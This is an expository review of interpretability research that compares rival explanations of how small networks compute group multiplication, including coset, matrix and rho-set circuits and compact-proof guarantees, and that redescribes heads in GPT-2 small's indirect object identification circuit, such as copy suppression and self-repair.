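All of these results fit the coset explanation. The left and right inputs represent different things, so swapping them reduces the network's accuracy to about chance. The cancellation still occurs when both signs are reversed, but not when only one is. The absolute value removes the ambiguity of an inactive neuron, which explains the very large drop in loss. Noise that raises the totals does more damage than noise that lowers them, because it activates neurons that should be inactive.

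The sign reversals aren't evidence against the matrix algorithm, though. Reversing the signs of two matrices leaves their product unchanged, since (−A)(−B) = AB. Reversing only one gives −AB, which turns the highest trace into the lowest, so the correct answer comes last. A network that multiplied matrices would therefore produce the same pattern, provided its multiplication also worked on the reversed matrices. The embedding swap provides little evidence either, because any explanation with separate encodings for the two inputs would predict a failure.

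Stander and colleagues put more weight on the absolute value, which they call a strange result that the matrix algorithm doesn't predict. The result is a success for their explanation, but the modulo 23 network in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* passes the same test. Because 23 is prime, the group's only subgroups are {0} and the whole group, so the network has no useful cosets to detect. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on a network that can't be using cosets and got results in the same direction.

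### The original evidence reconsidered

Stander and colleagues re-examined the four kinds of evidence for the matrix algorithm. They accept that the logits correlate with traces, but on their account the logit for c reflects how many cosets contain both ab and c. For the 25 questions about objects and places, this is the number of places where ab and c have the same object, which is also the trace of the permutation matrix for abc⁻¹. The standard irrep's trace is that number minus 1. In this case the two explanations predict the same logits up to a constant, so no correlation with the logits could distinguish them.

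"Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets" found the lookup tables only for the sign irrep. It also found that the weights concentrated on particular irreps, but interprets this as a side effect of the weights concentrating on cosets.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a lookup table. The left input of the example neuron is a weighted sum of the entries in the top row of a's permutation matrix, with weights 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The weights add up to zero, so the trivial part of the matrix cancels and only the standard irrep remains. Chughtai and colleagues measured how much of the embeddings consisted of such sums. This neuron would have fitted their description perfectly, although it does not contain the 4 × 4 matrices themselves.

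Stander and colleagues also found no evidence of matrix multiplication, again except for the sign irrep. This is the more serious objection, because Chughtai and colleagues had not derived the multiplication step. The top right entry of the matrix for ab is 1 if object 5 ends up in place 1. Multiplying the matrices would produce that entry by adding five products, one for each place object 5 could occupy between the two permutations. The coset neurons detect the same condition when two numbers cancel, without any products. So the hidden layer can contain information about ρ(ab), as Chughtai and colleagues found, even if the network never multiplies ρ(a) by ρ(b).

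Stander and colleagues didn't repeat all the earlier ablations, but their own also showed that the neurons concentrated on cosets and irreps were essential. Both explanations predict this because they identify largely the same weights.

### What each explanation leaves out

The best evidence for cosets is that the neurons' inputs take only a handful of values, which is the pattern that led Stander and colleagues to the coset explanation. The matrix algorithm doesn't explain this, because a weighted sum of the standard irrep's 16 matrix entries could take a different value for each of the 120 permutations.

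The output weights also support the coset explanation. The output weights of neurons that detect the same coset had an average correlation of 0.814. The average was −0.002 for neurons whose subgroups were different but of the same kind, such as the permutations that fix object 1 and those that fix object 2. These neurons often belong to the same irrep, so a neuron's effect on the logits is hard to predict from its irrep alone.

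But cosets don't explain why each neuron uses a single irrep. S5 has far more subgroups than irreps, and a neuron that only marked one coset would often mix several irreps. Excluding the trivial irrep, the mixture for one 12-member subgroup would be 55.6% one irrep and 44.4% another. In the trained networks, a neuron's values on the different cosets combine so that all irreps but one cancel. Stander and colleagues say they can't explain this. They also found that neurons for one subgroup concentrated on different irreps in different runs, and took this as a sign that the irrep has no role in the computation.

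Later theory makes that conclusion doubtful. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that, for any finite group, training drives each neuron towards a single irrep with probability one. The proof covers the early stage of training on the complete multiplication table, in networks that square their neurons' inputs instead of applying ReLU. It also shows that the weights' coefficients on the matrix entries form a table of rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of one row. The example neuron has this form, since it uses only the top row. The theorem supports what Chughtai and colleagues observed about irreps, but it doesn't explain what Stander and colleagues observed about cosets, because it doesn't require weights to be constant on cosets.

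Chughtai and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, though they knew about the work. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for urging them not to hold back for fear of offending him. An appendix to the 2023 paper contains a hint of the rival explanation. Chughtai and colleagues plotted the embeddings in two dimensions and saw the permutations cluster by the cosets of a subgroup with 12 members. They weren't sure the clusters meant anything, because the subgroup changed from run to run and the plotting method is partly random. According to Wu and colleagues, both papers described individual neurons correctly, but neither worked out precisely how the neurons combine.

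## A combined account of group multiplication and its test by proof

Wu and colleagues again trained the same kind of network on S5, with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons. Both earlier observations held in every network they examined. Each neuron's weights came from a single irrep, and its inputs were constant on cosets. To find out how the neurons together produce the right answer, they looked at which combination of an irrep's matrix entries each one uses.

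### Vectors that an irrep rearranges

Take five unit vectors at right angles in five-dimensional space, one for each place. A permutation matrix only rearranges them. Subtracting their average from each leaves five new vectors:

v₁ = (0.8, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2), v₂ = (−0.2, 0.8, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2), and so on.

These vectors lie in the four-dimensional space on which the standard irrep acts. The angle between any two is about 104.5°, and permutations still only rearrange them. Wu and colleagues call a finite set of vectors that an irrep rearranges in this way a ρ-set, after the usual symbol for a representation.

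With four objects, the same construction gives the corners of a tetrahedron, which Wu and colleagues recovered from the weights of a network trained on S4. The weights of another network, trained on the even permutations of five objects, contained the corners of an icosahedron.

A neuron's input is a single number, so the network gives it a vector's projection, the dot product with a fixed vector u. If u = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), the projections of v₁ to v₅ are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, which are the left inputs of Stander and colleagues' example neuron.

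### The circuit, term by term

For two input permutations a and b and a candidate answer c, Wu and colleagues' formula is

logit for c = −Σ (v·ρ(c)v′) × ReLU(v·ρ(a)u − u·ρ(b)v′).

The sum covers every ordered pair of vectors v and v′ from the ρ-set, which makes 25 pairs for the five vectors above. Each pair has its own neuron, or sometimes several that share the work. For the neuron with v = vᵢ and v′ = vⱼ, the parts of the formula have the following meanings:

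- v·ρ(a)u is the entry of u for the place from which a fills place i.
- u·ρ(b)v′ is the entry of u for the place where b puts object j.
- The difference between them is zero if ab puts object j in place i, because both entries then belong to the same place. Otherwise ReLU keeps the difference if it is positive.
- −v·ρ(c)v′ is the neuron's output weight. It is −0.8 if c puts object j in place i, and 0.2 if it doesn't.

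The 25 neurons therefore match the 25 questions about objects and places in the coset account. The formula also specifies how their outputs combine. With this u, the 25 outputs always add up to 40, since a and b only change which neuron produces which output. Giving every neuron a weight of 0.2 therefore adds 8 to every candidate's logit. The five neurons that match c's own placements get a further weight of −1, so the logit for c is 8 minus the sum of their outputs.

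For the correct answer, all five outputs are zero and the logit is 8. If c has two objects the wrong way round, two of its five neurons receive inputs of equal size and opposite sign. ReLU passes only the positive input. This lowers the logit by 2 if the two entries of u are neighbours, such as 4 and 2, and by 8 if they are 4 and −4. The highest logit for a wrong answer is therefore 6.

The same reasoning covers every wrong answer. A candidate's five inputs add up to zero, because each entry of u appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If any input isn't zero, at least one must be positive, and it lowers the logit. Wu and colleagues proved in general that the formula peaks at the correct answer for the standard irrep. For some other irreps, they gave only a heuristic argument.

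This also resolves the ambiguity of a silent neuron. In the coset account, a neuron needed a partner with reversed signs to detect when its total was negative. The ρ-set circuit needs no partners, because whenever one misplaced object produces a negative input, another produces a positive one.

The formula and a trace give the same ranking only at the top. Every candidate that swaps two objects leaves the other three in place, so all such candidates have the same trace, but their logits in the example range from 0 to 6. A calculation for this u shows that the trace would explain only about 53% of the variance in the circuit's logits. Chughtai and colleagues attributed the imperfect fit to approximate multiplication, but it may therefore arise partly because the circuit does not compute traces.

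The sign irrep has a simpler circuit. If s and t are the signs of a and b, then |s − t| = 1 − st. Two neurons compute |s − t|, and a bias (a constant added to each logit) removes the unwanted 1.

Wu and colleagues relabelled the vectors in the formula and found that the logit for c depends only on the permutation a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when c = ab. The correct answer's logit therefore exceeds the next highest by the same margin for all 14,400 input pairs. In the pizza algorithm, this margin shrinks for inputs on opposite sides of the circle.

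### How the two earlier observations fit together

Both observations follow from the formula. The left input v·ρ(a)u is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(a), so it uses only one irrep. It is also constant on cosets, because many permutations fix a given vector of the ρ-set. For v₅, these are the 24 permutations that fix object 5. They form a subgroup, and all permutations in the same coset of it send v₅ to the same vector.

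Neither observation implies the other. The trace of the standard irrep's matrix uses only one irrep, but it reaches its maximum only at the identity, so it can't be constant on the cosets of any subgroup with more than one member. Conversely, a function that is 1 on a coset and 0 elsewhere is constant on cosets, but its average isn't zero, so it contains the trivial irrep and at least one other.

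However, Wu and colleagues proved that a function with both properties must be a projection of a ρ-set. For any one neuron's left or right input, the new description is therefore logically equivalent to the two old ones combined. Its advantage is that it also describes relations between weights: all neurons in the circuit share the same u for both their left and right inputs, the input weights determine the output weights, and every pair of vectors has a neuron. Without these relations, the neurons would not be guaranteed to add up to a correct answer.

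### Which irreps networks learn most often

The formula needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so a circuit's size grows with the square of its ρ-set. Here are the smallest ρ-sets for the useful irreps of S5:

| Irrep | Matrix size | Vectors in smallest ρ-set | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 × 1 | 2 | 2, with a bias |
| Standard | 4 × 4 | 5 | 25 |
| One five-dimensional irrep | 5 × 5 | 6 | 36 |
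| Standard times sign | 4 × 4 | 10 | 100 |
| The other five-dimensional irrep | 5 × 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Six-dimensional | 6 × 6 | 20 | 400 |

Chughtai and colleagues had been puzzled that networks learned the standard irrep much more often than the other four-dimensional one. The two have matrices of the same size, but the second irrep also multiplies by the sign, which reverses some of the vectors. Its ρ-set must therefore also contain the negative of each vector, so a complete circuit needs at least 100 neurons instead of 25.

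Wu and colleagues report that ordering the irreps by ρ-set size matches the order of how often the 2023 networks learned them, while ordering by matrix size does not. They list 12 vectors for the second five-dimensional irrep, but its smallest ρ-set has only 10, one for each pair of objects, so size alone doesn't separate it from the standard irrep times the sign. The six-dimensional circuit wouldn't fit into 128 neurons, and none of Chughtai and colleagues' 50 networks used that irrep. Wu and colleagues found the match after the frequencies were known and for only one group, but it accounts for a pattern that neither earlier explanation could.

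### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues tested the account with compact proofs, a method that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). A compact proof guarantees a lower bound on a network's accuracy using less computation than testing every input. Testing every input gives the exact accuracy but requires the full computation, while asserting that the accuracy is at least zero requires none but is useless. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a high bound with little computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a test of both accuracy and simplicity.

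Gross and colleagues used an explanation of how the networks work to prove minimum accuracies for 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Testing all 16.8 million inputs took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations per network and gave an average accuracy of 99.92%. A proof that used only part of the explanation took about 2²⁵ operations and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95.3%. A proof that used the whole explanation took about 2²¹ operations but guaranteed only 70.2%. For proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be higher when a network's weights were closer to the idealized form in the explanation.

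For group multiplication, the proof has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealized network whose weights follow the ρ-set formula exactly.
2. Compute the margin by which its correct logit exceeds the next highest. Since this margin is the same for every input pair, one pair is enough.
3. For each pair, calculate a limit on how far the real network's logits can be from the idealized ones.
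4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this difference could overcome.

In the example above, the idealized network assigns a logit of 8 to the correct answer and 6 to the next-best answers. If the real logits are all within 0.9 of these values, the correct answer gets at least 7.1 and the others at most 6.9, so the real network must be right. If they could be off by 1.5, the proof can't guarantee a correct answer for that pair, although the network may still get it right. A wrong explanation can't inflate the result, because the proof compares the idealized network with the real weights.

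### Guarantees for 100 networks

Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks trained on S5, all of which were at or very close to 100% accuracy. Proofs based on the ρ-set account guaranteed 50.4% accuracy on average, compared with 0% for the coset account. The ρ-set proof took 0.75 seconds on average, while testing every pair took 2.20 seconds, and this advantage should grow with the size of the group. The 0.75 seconds doesn't include the search for each neuron's irrep and vectors. Wu and colleagues ran that search several times per network and kept the version with the highest guarantee.

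The guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and zero for about half, so hardly any network had a guarantee near the average of 50.4%. Wu and colleagues inspected the weights and found that 55 of the 100 networks fitted their account. The average guarantee for those 55 was 91.7%. Since 55% of 91.7% is 50.4%, the other 45 added practically nothing to the overall average.

Those 45 networks deviated from the account in one or both of two ways:

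- The vector u differed between neurons of the same irrep. The relabelling argument then fails, so the margin may vary from pair to pair. These networks had higher loss and larger weights, and Wu and colleagues suspect that training had settled on a poor solution.
- Neurons were missing for some pairs of vectors. Wu and colleagues speculate that the remaining neurons approximate the full sum, much as neurons in modular addition networks approximate an integral.

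Deviations were about as common on S4 (48% of networks) and much more common on the even permutations of five objects (78%). Missing pairs were the more frequent problem in groups whose ρ-sets are large relative to the group. Wu and colleagues doubled the hidden layer to 256 neurons and reduced the weight decay for the even permutations, but this made no significant difference, so a shortage of neurons is probably not the whole cause.

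The 91.7% shows that the account is nearly complete for the networks it fits. This is also supported by the fact that when Wu and colleagues replaced all the weights in those networks with their idealized values, the loss went down every time. But for a new S5 network about which nothing else is known, the relevant figure is the 50.4%. The proofs also exposed a gap that the earlier measures had missed, since all 100 networks had neurons with single irreps and coset-constant inputs.

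### What a guarantee of zero means

The coset account's guarantee of 0% mostly reflects how little the account specifies. To build its idealized network, Wu and colleagues averaged each neuron's inputs over the cosets and assumed the worst about everything the account left open. For instance, the account requires a neuron's total to be zero when the product is in the shared coset, but it doesn't require the total to be far from zero otherwise. It also leaves out the bias, which is large in practice. Wu and colleagues also trained networks without a bias, and the guarantee was still zero. The idealized networks gave correct answers by a positive margin, but the upper bound on their distance from the real networks was far larger than that margin.

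Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an empty guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation, and that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. Gross and colleagues ran into the same problem. Small errors that an explanation doesn't cover tend to cancel in a real network, but unless a proof shows why they cancel, its error limit has to allow for them adding up. In one of their calculations, this made the limit orders of magnitude larger than the true error, so the guarantee was trivial. The 0% is therefore better evidence that the coset account is incomplete than that it is false. The neurons in the ρ-set circuit do detect shared cosets, as Stander and colleagues said.

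Stander and colleagues' own tests have the opposite weakness, because an incorrect explanation can pass them. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on 128 networks that add modulo 53. The coset account can't apply to these networks because 53 is prime, yet every intervention had an effect in the same direction as on S5. Swapping the embeddings reduced accuracy from 99.55% to 3.85%, reversing one sign reduced it to zero, and reversing both left it at 99.69%. Noise with mean 1 reduced accuracy to 49.8%, compared with 83.2% for noise with mean −1.

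Replacing ReLU with the absolute value again lowered the networks' loss, from 0.071 to 0.0045. The ρ-set formula explains why this happens on S5. A candidate's positive and negative inputs have the same total size, so counting both doubles the differences between logits, which makes a network that is already correct more confident. Any circuit in which the linear half of the ReLU cancels therefore produces this improvement, which Stander and colleagues considered the most distinctive evidence for cosets.

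Compact proofs are less likely to support a wrong explanation, but they are much harder to produce. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to using them on larger models is that researchers have so far had to write each proof by hand.

### Why training favours single irreps

Wu and colleagues described trained networks but did not explain why training produces them. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* partly explains this by proving that training drives each neuron to a single irrep (together with its complex conjugate, if that is different) and makes the tables of coefficients for the neuron's left, right and output weights rank one.

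The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. Besides squared inputs and training on the complete multiplication table, it assumes that training takes infinitely small steps (gradient flow) and keeps each weight vector at a fixed length. It also assumes that the outputs are scaled down so much that the network's predictions stay close to uniform. This scaling justifies replacing the usual loss with a simpler one, but the paper shows only that the two losses lead to similar weights for a limited time, while the theorem describes the long-run result of training with the simpler loss.

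Under the simpler loss, neurons don't affect one another. Training changes each neuron's weights to increase a quantity that the paper calls energy. Each irrep contributes to the energy a product of its left, right and output coefficients. Because each product has three factors, the energy is higher when the neuron's strength is concentrated in one irrep. If two irreps share the strength equally, so that each factor is 1/√2, the products add up to 2 × (1/√2)³ ≈ 0.71, whereas one irrep with all the strength gives 1 (ignoring differences in matrix size). An even split can be an equilibrium, but any small imbalance grows, and random starting weights almost never lead exactly to such a point. For much the same reason, training reduces the table of coefficients within an irrep to rank one.

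The theorem supports Chughtai and colleagues' observation about single irreps. It also implies that the table for the output weights is a positive multiple of the product of the tables for the right and left inputs. Wu and colleagues had guessed this relation from modular addition and then confirmed it in their ReLU networks.

The matrix account may be exactly right about the logits of some networks with polynomial activations. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) analysed such networks under the assumption that neurons stay with the irrep they first select. They showed that with enough neurons on one irrep, the outputs that minimise the error are the traces from Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm. Their condition would require 768 neurons for the standard irrep of S5, about 30 times as many as the smallest ρ-set circuit uses. A ReLU network with 128 neurons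 might therefore well do something else.

The theorem doesn't explain which irreps Wu and colleagues' networks learn. In the paper's own experiments on S4, neurons more often learned irreps with larger matrices, because those irreps start out stronger in the random initial weights. On S5, networks with ReLU, weight decay and limited data tended to learn irreps with small ρ-sets. The set-ups differ in too many ways to tell which difference is responsible.

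### What the theorem leaves open about cosets

A rank-one table means that a neuron's input has the form v·ρ(a)u for some vectors v and u, as in the ρ-set formula. Marchetti and colleagues call the two claims essentially equivalent, which is true in a weak sense. The images of any vector under a finite group form a finite set that the group rearranges, but that set can be as large as the group itself. The vector v₁ has only five different rearrangements, so the permutations fall into five cosets of 24. The vector (4, 2, 0, −2, −4) has 120, one for each permutation, so a neuron that used it for v would have no useful cosets to detect.

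Nothing in the proof favours vectors like v₁. Once a neuron has settled on an irrep, its energy is the same for every choice of v and u that satisfies the rank-one relations. Neurons also don't affect one another under the simpler loss, so nothing would make them share the same u. The paper lists the distribution of the learned vectors in groups with larger irreps as an open problem. It does derive the distribution for commutative groups, except those with certain real-valued irreps, and there the phases spread evenly around the circle instead of gathering at a few points.

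The paper also proves perfect accuracy only for those commutative groups, although a network trained on a non-commutative group with 21 members achieved perfect accuracy in an experiment. The cosets in Wu and colleagues' networks may therefore depend on something the theorem leaves out, such as the ReLU or weight decay, but no one appears to have tested which factor is responsible.

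## The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small and its redescribed heads

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Unlike the arithmetic networks, which learned only one operation, it learned to predict the next token of ordinary web text, so the components behind any one behaviour probably contribute to other behaviours too. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how the model performs one task, which they call indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary".

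Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 first names, with the two names in either order. John, who appears twice, is the subject, and Mary is the indirect object. Their main measure is the logit difference, which is the indirect object's logit minus the subject's. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the indirect object had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

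### One sentence through 26 heads

The proposed algorithm finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the remaining one. Wang and colleagues looked for it in the attention heads, because only heads move information between tokens. A head's attention to each earlier token depends on how well that token's key matches a query computed at the current token. The head then copies information, called the value, from the tokens whose keys match best.

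In the example, duplicate token heads at the second "John" attend back to the first "John". Induction heads also detect the repetition, but they rely on previous token heads, which have already copied "John" onto the next word, "went". This copy causes the induction heads at the second "John" to attend to "went". Both mechanisms bring information about the position of the first "John" to the second.

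At the last word, "to", the S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and pass information from it into the queries of the name movers. The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. The label 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Class | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy each token to the next position |
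| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from a repeated name to its first occurrence |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Locate the first occurrence through the token after it |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
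| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

### Path patching

In ordinary activation patching, a change to one head spreads through everything that comes later. Wang and colleagues wanted to know which heads act on which others, so they introduced path patching, which confines the change to chosen routes. It works as follows:

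1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", and save what every head outputs.
2. Run the original sentence again, giving one head its output from the copy and holding all other heads at their original outputs. Record what reaches the destination, which may be the logits or the queries of another head.
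3. Run the original sentence a last time with only the destination's input changed, and measure the logit difference.

The copy has the same grammar but no repeated name, so it lacks the information that the task requires.

Wang and colleagues first patched the paths from individual heads to the logits. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. They then patched the paths to the queries of 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which led them to the four S-inhibition heads, and worked back from there to the start of the circuit.

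Wang and colleagues used separate tests to find out what each head does. The name movers gave the indirect object 59% of their attention on average. When the researchers simulated a name mover attending only to a given name, that name's logit was among the five highest in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. The negative name movers passed the same test with the sign reversed. Patching the S-inhibition heads moved the name movers' attention towards the first "John".

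### Three criteria and the gaps they exposed

To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average over the three-name sentences, and the logit difference fell by 0.46. The circuit therefore retained 87% of the model's performance, although such figures depend on the ablation method.

A faithful circuit can still leave out part of the mechanism. If a model has two parallel circuits for a task and a researcher finds only one, that circuit can do the task alone, but the model can still do the task without it. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to score alike after the researcher removes the same heads from both. The third criterion, minimality, requires every head in the circuit to affect the score in at least some setting.

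All 26 heads met the minimality criterion, though some changed the logit difference by little more than 1% of its original value. The circuit met the completeness criterion when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes, but not when they searched for the most damaging sets. In that search, the gap between the circuit and the model reached 3.09, almost as large as the model's logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues couldn't interpret them.

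Wang and colleagues also built a simpler circuit from 13 of the heads, with no negative or backup name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's, so faithfulness alone gives no reason to prefer the full circuit. The simpler circuit did worse on completeness when they removed whole classes of heads or random sets of heads, but about as badly as the full circuit in the targeted search.

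Wang and colleagues acknowledged gaps in their explanation. They didn't study the MLPs, although the model could no longer do the task when they removed every MLP after the first. They didn't know why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. For lack of time, they skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads. They could only guess why the model has heads that lower the correct answer's score and heads that take over when others are removed. Later researchers have redescribed both classes.

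### Negative name movers as copy suppressors

Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers keep the model from being too confident when it makes a mistake. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined one of these heads, 10.7, on general web text instead of IOI sentences and found that it has one main function, which isn't specific to names.

Given the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" as the next word because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which helps "war" become the top prediction. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. It also happens in an IOI sentence, because the name movers promote "Mary", which appears earlier in the sentence. Since "Mary" is the correct answer there, suppressing it makes the model's prediction worse.

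The head's weights fit this description. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, it lowers that token's logit more than almost any other, placing it among the ten most reduced. In an idealised set-up where the model is predicting a single token, the head attends most strongly to that same token in 95.7% of cases.

McDougall and colleagues then measured how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains. They removed everything from its output except two things: attention to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and the part of the output that lowers the logit of the attended token. They measured how far this changed the model's predicted probabilities, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The share explained is

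1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (divergence with the head averaged out).

The result was 76.9%. Restricting only the attention gave 95.2%, and restricting only the output gave 81.1%, so most of the unexplained effect comes from what the head writes rather than where it attends. The 76.9% figure covers the head's direct effect on the output, which is most of its effect on the loss. McDougall and colleagues don't claim to predict how strongly the head will act in a given context.

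Both negative heads are still part of the IOI circuit, and they do lower the correct name's logit. But the label "negative name mover" describes how copy suppression appears on one kind of sentence, not the heads' general function. One of the two heads also ranked first in a different test, which used repeated sequences of random tokens. There it lowered the logit of the token that should come next.

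Wang and colleagues' guess about hedging may still be partly right. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. McDougall and colleagues caution that this change in confidence could be a side effect rather than the reason such heads develop.

### Backup name movers and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected it to fall much further. They repeated the path patching on the model with those heads knocked out and found that other heads now had large direct effects on the logits. They picked the eight strongest that had no other role in the circuit, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary, and named them backup name movers.

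Of the eight backup heads, four behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names, one prefers the first "John" and one prefers the second. The name "backup" is misleading for at least two of them, 9.0 and 9.7, because they can't respond to the loss of a name mover. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and the only name mover outside layer 9 comes later, in layer 10. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which uses the circuit as a test case, leaves these two heads out of its predictions for a similar reason.

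Other heads do respond when the name movers are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that head 10.6's direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.07 to 0.21, while that of a randomly chosen head stayed near zero. Even in the intact model, head 10.6 gave 29% of its attention to the indirect object.

Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network and so encourages redundancy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They removed whole attention layers while the model completed factual statements, and for the middle layers, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. They say this disproves the dropout hypothesis. It shows that self-repair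 doesn't need dropout, though dropout could still have strengthened it in GPT-2.

Copy suppression is one of several ways later heads compensate when the name movers are removed, because a head that suppresses copied words has less to suppress once the copying stops. McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers and summed the changes in later heads' contributions to the logit difference. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total.

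The backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, and more when the copying stops. McDougall and colleagues tested whether these heads respond to the part of the name movers' output that raises the name's logit. Removing that part made little difference for most backup heads, so they must be responding to something else in the output, which nobody has identified.

Another mechanism involves no head at all. Just before computing the logits, GPT-2 applies layer normalization, which divides the residual stream by a factor S that grows with its overall size. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, showed that removing a head often makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller factor S′ and all the remaining contributions grow. The change in the correct logit is

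(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution.

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes S/S′ = 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. More than half of the head's contribution seems to have been replaced, although no other component's output has changed.

Rushing and Nanda estimate layer normalization's role at roughly 30%. In some places this is a share of the self-repair and in another a share of the head's original contribution, and they advise against reading it as precise. The figure also comes from removing single heads on general text. In IOI sentences, layer normalization can only scale up the remaining logit difference. If the name movers had supplied half of the original difference, the layer normalization divisor S would have to halve to make up for their loss.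 Most of the repair in this circuit therefore probably comes from other heads.

Rushing and Nanda also question whether the backup heads are a separate kind of component. On ordinary text, these heads sometimes move names even when no heads have been removed. They also start doing so on IOI sentences when given the input the name movers normally get. This suggests that both groups can do the same job, and that the name movers do it first on IOI sentences.

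### What the S-inhibition heads pass on

The S-inhibition heads could reduce the name movers' attention to "John" by passing on either the name itself or its position. A name signal would reduce attention to every "John", while a position signal would reduce attention to that place whatever name is there. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by replacing the heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. For instance, changing all the names to random ones but keeping the pattern of repetition makes the name signal useless and leaves the position signal intact. Swapping the first two names reverses the position signal but leaves the name signal intact.

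| Name signal | Logit difference, original position signal | Logit difference, reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

These values are close to 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed name signal. The position signal, which comes from the duplicate token and induction heads, has more than twice the effect of the name signal. Patching those heads with altered positions did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads, while patching them with only the names changed did less than 8% as much.

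*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) supports the importance of the four S-inhibition heads. It searched for the smallest set of heads that would reach a score of 0.9 when their outputs at the last token were replaced with those from another prompt, and found a set of three, all S-inhibition heads. No single head in the model scored above 0.073, and no pair scored above 0.466.

It was less clear what "position" meant. Wang and colleagues expected it to be mostly the distance between the two occurrences of "John". Lengthening the opening before the names barely changed the logit difference (3.57 instead of 3.56), which rules out absolute position. But all 15 of their templates join the names with "and", so the distance between the two occurrences always varied with whether the first came before or after "and".

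Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the word "and" was key to how the model performs indirect object identification (IOI). A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers interpret each item, or feature, by looking at the text that activates it. In layer 5, which contains three of the circuit's induction heads, Kissane and colleagues removed features one at a time and found three that mattered for IOI. All three seemed to respond to repeated words that had earlier appeared just before or after "and".

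They then tested this idea without the autoencoder, by replacing the attention output of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered sentences. In one version, they changed all the names and added text at the start and between the two occurrences of "John", but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of the logit difference, relative to zeroing those outputs. In another version, they changed just "and" to "alongside", and the model retained only 43%.

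This is good evidence that distance is not the main signal. The data don't support the claim that the side of "and" is the only signal, since 43% is well above zero. Some of the information must remain after the change to "alongside", perhaps because that word also links two names.

### The two name orders

Wang and colleagues (2022) averaged over both orders of the names. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, analysed one sentence in each order, using sparse autoencoders and a related method for the MLPs. The features they found differed between the two sentences but belonged to heads similar to those in the original circuit. Of the ten heads they list, seven are in the corresponding class of that circuit.

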